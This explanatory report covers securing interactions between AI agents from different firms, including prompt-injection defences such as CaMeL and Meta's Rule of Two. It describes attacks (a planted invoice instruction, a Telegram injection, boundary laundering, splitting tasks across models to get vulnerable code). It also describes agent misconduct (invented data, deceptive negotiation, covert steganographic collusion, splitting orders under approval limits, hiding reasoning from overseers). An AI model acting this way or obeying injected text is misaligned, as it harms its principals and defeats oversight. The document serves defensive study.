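# Governance proposals for secure interaction between AI agents

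## Why interaction between agents creates its own security problem

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it plan a step, act through tools such as a browser or a payment service, observe the result and continue. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. Some agents have begun to give each other work, exchange messages and operate in shared files, accounts and markets, sometimes across company boundaries. Standards bodies, governments and researchers have proposed ways to secure these interactions. The proposals cover how an agent shows who it acts for, what it may do and whether it may pass that permission on, how agents communicate, how people monitor them, what organisations should agree before their agents deal with each other, and what standards and law should require.

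These proposals draw on both security engineering and governance. Security engineering means designing systems that prevent or limit unauthorised actions by technical means, such as a payment service that rejects every order above a fixed sum. Governance means assigning duties, rules, checks and consequences to the people and organisations behind the agents, as when a contract obliges a company to honour whatever its agent orders. The difference matters because a rule works only on people whom someone can identify and hold to it, while a technical limit acts on the agent directly.

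A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect what each other knows or does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, counts a shared file system as a link between agents, just as it counts a direct message. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its deployer is the organisation that puts it to work and sets its permissions. The two can differ. When a bank offers its customers an assistant, the bank is the deployer and each customer is a principal.

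A manufacturer's purchasing agent might negotiate the price and delivery of components with a supplier's sales agent, then hire a third firm's freight-booking agent to arrange transport. Each firm is both deployer and principal of its own agent, and none of them controls the other two.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate carrier rates for freight operators. In both cases the other side is still mostly human. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in several industries, found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents to each other by design. Evidence about how agents from different firms interact therefore comes mostly from experiments, simulations and older trading software, and there is little public data on failures in deployed systems.

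### Why secure parts do not make a secure system

Even if each of the three firms tests its own agent thoroughly and each agent passes, the three together may not be secure. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that a system can lack it even though every part has it. A test of one agent covers the inputs that the testers thought of. In use, the agent's inputs include whatever the other agents produce, and those outputs depend in turn on what the first agent sent them.

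Errors spread along these links because an agent often cannot independently check what another agent gives it. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. The search took four days and more than eight hours of every agent's time, according to Reid and colleagues, and it continued even though people repeatedly told the agents that there was no list. Nobody had attacked the system, and creating a file was a routine action in that workspace.

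That is one anecdote about models that are now old. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) reports an experiment that measured a milder form of the same effect. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite it answered ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A current model would presumably lose less per step, but the loss still accumulates with the number of steps, and a test of a single rewrite would show little of it. In the purchasing example, a sales agent that garbles a pallet's weight causes the freight agent to book the wrong lorry, even though the freight agent has worked as its maker intended.

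Hostile instructions can travel the same way. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction, and an agent that obeys it may pass it on to the next agent. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, 60 of them duplicate posts by one actor. This count does not measure how many agents obeyed.

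Harm can also come from actions that are each permitted. For example, every seller is allowed to look at a competitor's price and change its own. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations, according to a study by Assad and colleagues that Reid and colleagues cite. The algorithms had no channel to communicate with each other. They were not language models, and a rise that follows adoption is weaker evidence than an experiment. But the case shows why checking each action separately may find nothing wrong, because each price change was permitted and the harm came from the pattern of changes. The manufacturer's secrets can leak in a similar way. Its purchasing agent may properly tell the freight agent that a delivery is urgent, and the freight agent may properly ask the supplier for an early loading slot. The supplier's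 sales agent can then infer that the manufacturer is short of parts and raise the price.

### When models share the same faults

Redundancy is an old remedy for unreliable parts, and a company can apply it to AI by having a second model check the first or by letting several models vote. This depends on the models failing in different cases. If fifteen models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority of them would be right on about 98% of questions.

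Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how far that independence holds. Using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, they measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered wrongly. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. On average, the models' errors matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most questions had ten options, and errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

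The often-repeated 60% figure holds only for HELM, although Reid and colleagues apply it to the whole collection of more than 350 models. The Hugging Face figure is lower but further above chance, at more than three times the random rate, compared with somewhat less than twice on HELM.

Pairs of models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared company and architecture. Buying the checking model from a different vendor therefore helps, but perhaps less than the buyer expects, and the benefit may shrink as models improve. In the same study, models that graded other models' answers overrated those less accurate than themselves, because each grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

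These numbers cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they do not give the chance that a second model will miss an error; often the second model answers correctly. A single tempting wrong option, or a mistake in the answer key, would also raise agreement. Reading a contract is also a different task from answering multiple-choice questions. Still, a newer and much narrower test had a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting did not always select it.

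The manufacturer's engineers can choose different models for purchasing and for checking, but they cannot see which model runs the supplier's sales agent or the freight agent, and the three firms may well have bought from the same few vendors. Using different models would not fully solve the problem either, since the invented list in the AI Village spread among agents from different companies.

### Attackers, rivals and uninstructed actions

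Harm between agents can start with an outside attacker, with an agent that serves a rival principal, or with an uninstructed action, which is something significant that an agent does without direction from its operator or an attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend that analysts record where the intent behind a harm came from, because the damage may look identical in all three cases but the place to intervene differs.

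Conventional security is most useful against outside attackers, but an attacker can do more with several agents than with one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues (2024) tried to obtain deliberately vulnerable code. They used Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, and a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards they had disabled. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers sent the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the task to the capable model and the openly harmful parts to the weak one, success rose to 43%. The percentages are specific to 2024 models, but the method applies to any pair in which one model is capable enough for the difficult parts and the other will carry out the harmful ones. Better refusals in the capable model would not have helped much, since the requests it received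 looked harmless.

A rival principal poses a different problem, because its agent is authorised to take part. The supplier legitimately wants a high price and the manufacturer a low one. A system that admits only authorised parties will let the supplier's sales agent in, but the agent may still overstate demand for a part or falsely claim that a lower price is impossible. Reid and colleagues describe two patterns from research on simulated trading and negotiation. An agent may misrepresent its position to get a deal ("cheap talk"), or deal fairly until the stakes are high and then defect ("last-mile betrayal"). It is not known how often deployed agents do either.

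Agents do things they weren't told to do because instructions are always incomplete. If the purchasing agent is told to have the parts in the factory by Friday, it may split one large order into several small ones, each just below the sum that needs a manager's approval. Simulations suggest that such conduct can be common when a limit goes unstated. In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a similar renewable resource. With neutral instructions, they exhausted it quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. A human employee would more often recognise the unstated limit, and could also lose their job for ignoring it.

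The categories overlap in practice. If the sales agent reports stock that does not exist, the supplier may have told it to lie, an intruder may have altered its instructions, or it may have made the false claim while following an instruction to close more sales. The manufacturer receives the same message in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If the supplier ordered the lie, the remedy is a claim against the supplier. If there was an intrusion, the supplier's systems need repair. In the third case, somebody has to change the agent's goals or restrict what it can assert, and until then the supplier may sincerely deny any wrongdoing.

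### How the deployer's reach shrinks

The manufacturer's options for addressing these problems depend on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. In the single setting, which they call "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent. In the federated setting, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed or that a platform has set. In the open setting, there is no common authority, and shared standards apply only where participants adopt them voluntarily.

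In the single setting, the manufacturer owns the component plant and the haulage business and runs all three agents itself, so it can set each agent's goals, read every log and shut the whole system down. In the federated setting, the three firms are independent but trade on a platform whose terms they have all accepted. The manufacturer depends on the other firms and the platform for everything beyond its own agent. In the open setting, the purchasing agent finds an unfamiliar sales agent on the web and hires a freight agent that the sales agent recommends. The manufacturer may not know which company operates either of them, or whether a given counterpart is an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise a deployer in that position to assume that any counterpart may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

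| What the manufacturer wants to do | Single setting | Federated setting | Open setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set goals and permissions | For all three agents | For its purchasing agent; shared rules bind the other firms | For its purchasing agent only |
| Reconstruct a failed order | From its own logs | From its own logs and those the other firms agree to share | From its own logs, which stop at its boundary |
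| Test the agents together | In its own test environment | In joint exercises, or against stand-ins it builds | Against stand-ins it builds |
| Undo a mistaken order | By its own decision, while the goods stay in-house | Through a cancellation period or a dispute process | If the counterpart cooperates, or a court can reach it |

The manufacturer still controls its own agent and can limit what that agent spends, reveals or signs. But it can no longer see the interaction as a whole, which is where the spreading errors and the harmful price patterns occur. Restoring some of that visibility would require other firms to take part, or public infrastructure that no single firm can build.

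The setting depends on more than ownership. Reid and colleagues treat any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, so two divisions of one company with separate rules and targets may already be in the federated setting. They also write that an organisation enters the federated or the open setting by choosing to operate there, which fits poorly with their own warnings. If the supplier replaces a sales clerk with an agent behind the same e-mail address, the manufacturer's purchasing system gains a second agent, under someone else's control, without any decision by the manufacturer. A counterpart can also move an agent out of the setting its deployer planned for. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated this with an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. A prompt injection made the agent set up a new chat connection and then accept messages through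 it from an attacker's Telegram bot. A deployer that wants to know its setting therefore has to keep checking what its agents are connected to.

### A proposed research field and its trade-offs

Researchers have classified these failures in two main ways. Hammond and colleagues sort them by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, such as when a purchasing agent takes "delivery date" to mean the day of arrival and the freight agent takes it to mean the day of dispatch. Conflict arises between agents with different goals, such as two buyers' agents that bid a scarce part up to a ruinous price. Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else, as when the sales agents of two competing suppliers keep prices high together. These distinctions are useful because a remedy for one class of failure can worsen another. For example, better communication reduces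 miscoordination but also makes collusion easier.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues start from threats. They propose "multi-agent security" as a separate field to study dangers that emerge or grow through interaction between agents, and the defences, protocols and institutions that might contain them. The name dates from a 2023 workshop. They argue that the field is needed because cryptographers have long studied protocols among parties who distrust each other, but not parties that converse freely in natural language, while AI security research has concentrated on attacks against a single model.

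Their list has ten classes of threat. Five apply directly to the purchasing example: leaks of private information as agents summarise and forward it, secret collusion, exploitation of a weaker party, local failures that spread through a network, and conflicts between private gain and common interest. The other five are swarms of agents that overwhelm a target, attacks that combine different models as Jones and colleagues did, attacks on the agents or people doing the overseeing, attacks through physical machines such as robots, and manipulation of people and institutions at scale. The list deliberately includes threats that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible but that nobody has yet seen widely in practice. Designers can use it to see what they should consider, but it gives little help to a company deciding which threat to spend money on first.

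Perhaps the most useful part of the proposal for governance is its insistence that security measures can make a system less useful. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give an example with measurements. Agents can hide messages in ordinary text through small choices of wording, a technique called steganography. Paraphrasing every message before it reaches the next agent should destroy the hidden signal and keep the meaning. Researchers tried this in ChatDev, a system in which several language-model agents write software together, on 50 attempts at building small games. Without paraphrasing, 15 attempts passed, compared with 4 with simple paraphrasing and 3 with paraphrasing that took account of the context. Paraphrasing still left some capacity for hidden messages. Fifty attempts by agents that often failed even without paraphrasing are too little evidence for a general estimate of how much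 paraphrasing reduces performance, and stronger agents might cope better with reworded messages. But the result is a reason not to assume that such a filter is harmless.

Security requirements can also conflict with one another. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues define this trade-off only briefly, but their discussion of collusion contains an example. Several governance proposals would give agents a public-key infrastructure, a system of cryptographic keys and certificates with which they could prove who they are. Honest firms need something like this to recognise each other's agents, but colluding agents could use the same keys to set up a hidden channel and confirm each other's identity. Withholding the keys would hurt honest firms and might do little to stop determined colluders, because a scheme published by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir in 2026 lets two parties establish a secret covertly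 without any such infrastructure.

Monitoring involves a similar tension. Reid and colleagues call an agent's written reasoning one of the best available ways to understand its decisions, but warn that penalising what overseers find there may push agents to express themselves in ways overseers cannot read. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that some hidden coordination may be impossible to distinguish from normal traffic, even for an observer who sees every message. For high-stakes systems, they therefore recommend limits on permissions, resources and shared state that cap the worst possible damage whether or not anyone detects the misconduct.

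## What security engineering can enforce

A limit on an agent holds reliably only if it sits outside the language model. Developers can train a model to refuse suspicious instructions, or they can put a filter in front of it, usually a second model that classifies incoming text as harmless or as a prompt injection. Both are probabilistic defences. Their behaviour comes from training, so testers can only measure how often they work on the attacks tried, and an untested wording may get through. A deterministic defence is a fixed rule in ordinary software that always allows or always blocks a given action, whatever text led the agent to attempt it. If a payment service rejects every recipient that is not on a list of approved accounts, an attacker cannot get a payment to any other account through by rewording the injection.

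### What filters achieve

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that filters and trained refusals offer no formal guarantee, because some attacks generally succeed when testers adapt them to the particular defence. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write that a filter makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to deceive two models instead of one. But they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe while both the agents and their defences rely on the current kind of language model.

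A fixed set of test attacks can make a defence look better than it is. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack from a selection of existing benchmark cases succeeded, with or without a defence, because the underlying model was recent. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 7.5% with either of two filters (a DeBERTa classifier and PromptArmor), and 2.5% with CaMeL, a design built on fixed checks. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with DeBERTa and 27.5% with CaMeL. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single attack. A company that can tolerate an occasional successful attack might sensibly choose PromptArmor.

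A still smaller test found no benefit from a filter. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), an agent made unauthorised transfers in four of six attacked runs of simulated banking tasks, both with and without a scanner from Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit. The tasks came from AgentDojo, the benchmark behind most of the figures in this section. AgentDojo gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in office, chat, banking and travel software, plants instructions in the data the agent reads, and then checks the state of the simulated software. One of those checks wrongly counted any transfer to the attacker as a success, although the attack was meant to leak an account number in the payment's subject line.

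### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Much of the recent work on deterministic protection starts from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL assumes that a model may obey hostile text it reads, and tries to prevent harm when it does.

Suppose a manager at the manufacturer asks the purchasing agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice if it matches the order. CaMeL handles the request with two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. The "privileged" model sees only the manager's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

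```
invoice = read_file("latest_invoice")
details = quarantined_model("Extract order number, amount, account", invoice)
order   = look_up_order(details.order_number)
if details.amount == order.amount:
    send_payment(details.account, details.amount)
```

The program fixes which tools can run, and under what conditions, before any part of the system reads the invoice. The "quarantined" model, which has no tools, then reads the invoice and can return only the values the program specifies. The privileged model never receives those values.

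The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Before a tool call with consequences, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source. Labels permit finer distinctions than a restriction on the agent's connections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send e-mail can leak data in a plausible e-mail.

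Now suppose the invoice contains a line in tiny white type saying that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number and an instruction to e-mail the buyer's price list to an outside address.

The price list is not sent out, however thoroughly the text deceives the quarantined model, because the program has no step that sends e-mail. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking suite and found 97 in which the attack needs a step that the plan would never contain. Even these are safe only if the plan contains little beyond what the task needs. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and with policies switched off, an attacker could then choose which branch ran.

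The changed account is harder to stop because the program already contains a payment, and the attacker only has to alter the recipient. Separating the two models does not help, since the quarantined model extracts a false account number just as it would a genuine one. The label can stop the payment even if nobody recognises the sentence as an attack. If the policy accepts a recipient only from the manufacturer's supplier register or from the manager, the interpreter checks the label, which shows that the account number came from the invoice, and refuses the payment.

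### Choosing the rule

The same mechanism would have allowed a payment to the attacker under a different policy, such as the sample rule for a shopping agent in *Environment Steering* (2026). That rule allows a transfer only if the recipient's account number appears in a bill the agent has fetched. It blocks payment to an account mentioned only in a chat message, but the attacker's account number appears in the manufacturer's bill.

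A stricter rule can block legitimate payments. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a rule that allows payments only to parties whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The rule blocked every attempt to pay the attacker, but it also blocked the genuine payment because the genuine account number, like the attacker's, appeared only in the file.

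Garby and colleagues offer a way around this. Before their agent's planning model has seen any outside data, it may declare that the program can treat certain untrusted data as trusted, which they call endorsement. A request to pay whatever a file specifies then works, and the attacker succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the attacker had replaced the contents of the file that the user had asked the agent to follow. The same case arose in CaMeL's original evaluation, and Debenedetti and colleagues placed it outside what their design is meant to stop. Labels can't distinguish the true account number from the false one here, because they record where a value came from and both numbers come from the same file.

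The manufacturer has the same difficulty when its supplier really changes banks, because the genuine notice looks like the attack. The policy can block both, and then someone has to call the supplier on a known number and correct the register.

### What the protection costs

Yu and colleagues give CaMeL's headline result as 77% of AgentDojo's tasks completed, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. Across the six model configurations in CaMeL's main evaluation, task completion fell by 3 to 32 percentage points, and for some models no attack succeeded.

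Later reruns by other teams found CaMeL less useful. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design that keeps the usual loop in which an agent acts and then reconsiders, completed 59 and let a few attacks through. The researchers were presenting their own design, and they had to adapt CaMeL's code to the test, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed. Nikolaou and colleagues, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, report counts that put CaMeL at 49 of 97.

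Part of the loss comes from the policies. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with policies off and 18 with them on. With policies on, every attack failed in the runs that finished.

Separating planning from reading itself reduces performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent directs four others. Five models lost 21.6 percentage points on average, and the two strongest lost 13.4. Most failures arose because the privileged model must commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the invoice turns out to cover two orders, an ordinary agent looks up the second one, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program.

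In these results, the loss from using CaMeL varies too much with the model, the policies and the kind of task for any single figure to be worth quoting. The loss may well shrink as models improve, since the strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests generally lost the least.

Some newer systems try to add a deterministic check with less redesign. NOMOS leaves the agent unchanged and puts a gate in front of its tools. The gate checks each proposed call against fixed rules, using only facts from real tool results and from what the user wrote. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it cut the success rate of attacks from 46.5% to zero, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. With only 16 different tasks, that drop could be due to chance. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent still diverted a payment to somebody in the account's history, because the rule permits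 such payments.

The choice of policy also affects how much an agent is allowed to do. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on AgentDojo. One forbids any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted content. The other restricts each action according to where its details came from, so it permits some actions that the first forbids.

CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they would not catch a purchasing agent that splits an order to stay below the approval limit. CaMeLoT adds a check on the whole program before it runs. It translates the program into a finite set of states and tests them against rules about the order of actions, such as requiring an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this way. The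 other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file.

The researchers also wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. But the researchers had picked rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the test demonstrates the idea without measuring CaMeLoT's advantage. Enforcing a rule against split orders would require adding up orders across separate requests. The manufacturer's ordering system already stores those orders, so it is probably a better place for the rule than either tool.

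### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Few companies will want to run a custom interpreter for every agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, describe six simpler ways to build an agent. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What the agent loses |
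|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Showing the model the results of the actions it picks from a fixed list | Requests that the designers did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | Letting data add or change steps in the plan | The chance to change course after reading something |
| Map-reduce | Letting a model that reads one outside document use harmful tools or pass on unchecked text | Tasks that do not split into separate documents |
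| Dual LLM | Letting the model with tools read untrusted text | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code then execute (CaMeL's pattern) | Letting untrusted text alter the program | Steps that nobody could foresee when the program was written |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt in view when the model writes its answer | Details of the request that the answer might have needed |

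The patterns protect different things. Map-reduce would suit sorting the manufacturer's incoming mail. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a hostile file can at worst be mislabeled as one. Plan-then-execute would not have stopped the false bank account, because it protects the steps from tampering but not the values used in them. It can also make an agent much less useful. For instance, an agent that answers questions from a database can no longer look at a result and decide whether it needs another query.

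Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is coarser and easier to apply. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check must validate them.

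Each permitted pair limits what the agent can do. An e-mail agent without untrustworthy input can read messages only from known senders. A browsing agent without sensitive access has to work in an isolated browser with no logged-in accounts, and a travel agent that can't act externally on its own has to ask before it books. An agent can sometimes change pairs partway through a session. For example, it might search the web and then get access to internal files, as long as it loses its outside connections at that moment.

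The purchasing agent needs all three properties because it reads the supplier's messages, knows the highest price the manufacturer will pay, and makes offers. Under Meta's rule, a manager would have to approve those offers, which removes much of the reason for having the agent. Approval may also be a weak safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and Meta acknowledges that its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection. It does not cover an agent's own mistakes, and it leaves the design of the controls to the developer.

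### What the guarantee assumes

A deterministic check enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the written policies of an airline and a retailer into rules for their gate. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool for an unauthenticated user, including the two that perform the authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues also replayed recorded sessions and found a rule that looked sound but would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs where the agent had done its task properly. Such tests catch rules that cannot work or that obstruct normal business, but they don't show that the company's written policy is right.

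The interpreter also has to be correct, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's. Suppose a program must not reveal whether an account balance is high. CaMeL blocks an e-mail that depends directly on the balance. But a program can set a variable to "rich", then change it to "not rich" if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, and a later step can send an e-mail that depends on it. Information also leaks through the loop that retries failed programs, which lies outside the tracked part of the system. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that such errors are hard to rule out in Python, because features like exceptions and dynamic typing obscure where information flows.

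Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and proved its tracking correct with a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof. That should rule out leaks like the one through the unchanged variable. The proof doesn't cover the labels on incoming data, which depend on somebody deciding which sources to trust. If a clerk has already entered a forged account number in the supplier register, the interpreter will treat it as trustworthy. The manager's request is also trusted, so if the manager pastes part of the supplier's e-mail into it, the privileged model receives that text as an instruction.

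### When another agent receives the data

The labels exist only inside the interpreter that maintains them. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed what can happen when data crosses that boundary, using three agents that each ran under CaMeL without added policies. One agent read a database, another sent messages, and an orchestrator directed both. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to e-mail the applicants' data to an outside address.

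The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the attacker's sentence, into its instruction to the messaging agent. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and the messaging agent's user is the orchestrator. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore treated the planted sentence as part of the request and wrote a program with an extra step that sent the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

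They also prove that the problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents where a tool returns untrusted data. For some request, that data shapes another agent's plan, even though each agent is secure by itself. The proof assumes that agents can pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. Preventing this would rule out most useful combinations of agents.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and a set of values, which it does not. The sender's interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their labels when they pass to the receiving agent. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

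Most of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might. The improvement from 0.2% to zero is tiny and matters mainly because every attack that got past individual CaMeL had crossed a boundary in this way. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. Multi-CaMeL's interpreter extends CaMeL's and may miss the same hidden dependencies.

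All of this requires both sides of every boundary to use the same protocol, which one organisation can arrange for its own agents. The agents of the manufacturer, the supplier and the freight firm deal with each other as equals, with no single agent at the top, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave that case open.

Labels would therefore not stop the freight agent from telling the supplier that a delivery is urgent. The manufacturer's interpreter can check that the freight firm is allowed to read this fact, but the freight firm may have no interpreter, or one that ignores outside labels. A common message format could carry the label along, but the freight firm could still disregard it.

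Labels on incoming data are no more dependable. If the freight agent sends an account number labeled as coming from the supplier's official records, the manufacturer has only the freight firm's word that the label is correct. The manufacturer can protect itself by treating all outside data as untrusted, but its policy will then also block the freight firm's genuine account number until someone at the manufacturer confirms it.

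## Identifying agents and the parties responsible for them

When the freight agent sends an account number with a label attached, the manufacturer needs to know whether the message came from the freight firm and whom to hold responsible if the label is false. A digital signature can verify where the message came from. Holding someone responsible requires a record that ties the signing key to a company or person within a court's jurisdiction. Proposals for agent identity therefore usually combine a credential, which is data that a system accepts as proof of a caller's identity, with a registry that records who is responsible for the credential's holder.

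The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in *Back to the Future* (August 2026) that people commonly share their passwords with agents, both at home and at work. If a purchasing agent logs in to a supplier's portal with its manager's password, the supplier's records will show that the manager placed every order. The manager then can't prove that the agent placed a particular order, and could also blame the agent for an order the manager placed.

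### Model, instance, deployer and principal

"The agent's identity" can mean the identity of the language model, one running copy (an instance), the deployer or the principal. If the freight agent books a lorry that is too small, knowing each of these helps with a different part of dealing with the mistake.

| Identity | Question it answers after a failure | In the case of the lorry |
|---|---|---|
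| Model | Could other agents fail in the same way? | Other firms that use this model may want to check their bookings |
| Instance | Which copy acted, and on what information? | Engineers know which log to read and which process to stop |
| Deployer | Who set the permissions and can repair the agent? | The freight firm's staff are the people to call |
| Principal | For whom did the agent act? | The manufacturer knows against whom it may have a claim |

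The freight firm is both deployer and principal here, so its name identifies both. A bank's assistant acts for a customer, so the bank's name alone does not show whose money the assistant was moving. The model's name is the least useful for assigning responsibility, since thousands of unrelated companies may use the same model.

It helps to collect this information before anything goes wrong. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the report from a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants, stresses detailed records of deployed models, agents, identities and outside suppliers.

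### What an agent ID could carry

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the instance available to anyone who has to deal with it. The paper draws an analogy with aircraft, where identifying a particular Boeing 747 also leads to information about other 747s. An agent's ID could likewise lead to the underlying system's safety certifications, and show whom to investigate after an incident and whom to contact to shut the agent down. The most detailed version of the proposal relies on deployers to supply the IDs.

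*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates three functions that are easy to confuse when a single ID serves all three. Identity binding ties an agent or its actions to a person or a legal entity. Certification supports claims about the agent's behaviour or properties. The agent ID distinguishes one agent from another, and such information can be attached to it. A supplier dealing with a purchasing agent may care only about identity binding. If a solvent company must honour whatever the agent orders, the supplier can do without certification of the agent's negotiating skill.

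Chan and colleagues expect IDs to spread because parties who want the information can give others a reason to supply it. A freight marketplace could refuse bookings from agents without an ID, or ask them for a deposit. A government could require IDs for certain activities. Adoption is hard to start because an ID brings its holder little benefit until enough counterparties check for it, and a marketplace that turns away unidentified agents too early loses business. Both papers set out designs and research questions but do not test whether IDs reduce harm.

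### From registration to withdrawal

Large companies already give each running program, or "workload", a cryptographic name, a practice called workload identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) as a candidate for agents, along with SPIRE, a program that implements it.

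To register the purchasing agent with SPIRE, an engineer at the manufacturer records a name for it and the features SPIRE uses to identify the program, such as the machine it runs on, the account it runs under and a fingerprint of its software. SPIRE does not need the name of the manager responsible for the agent, the model it uses or the number to call at night, so the manufacturer has to keep those in its own registry.

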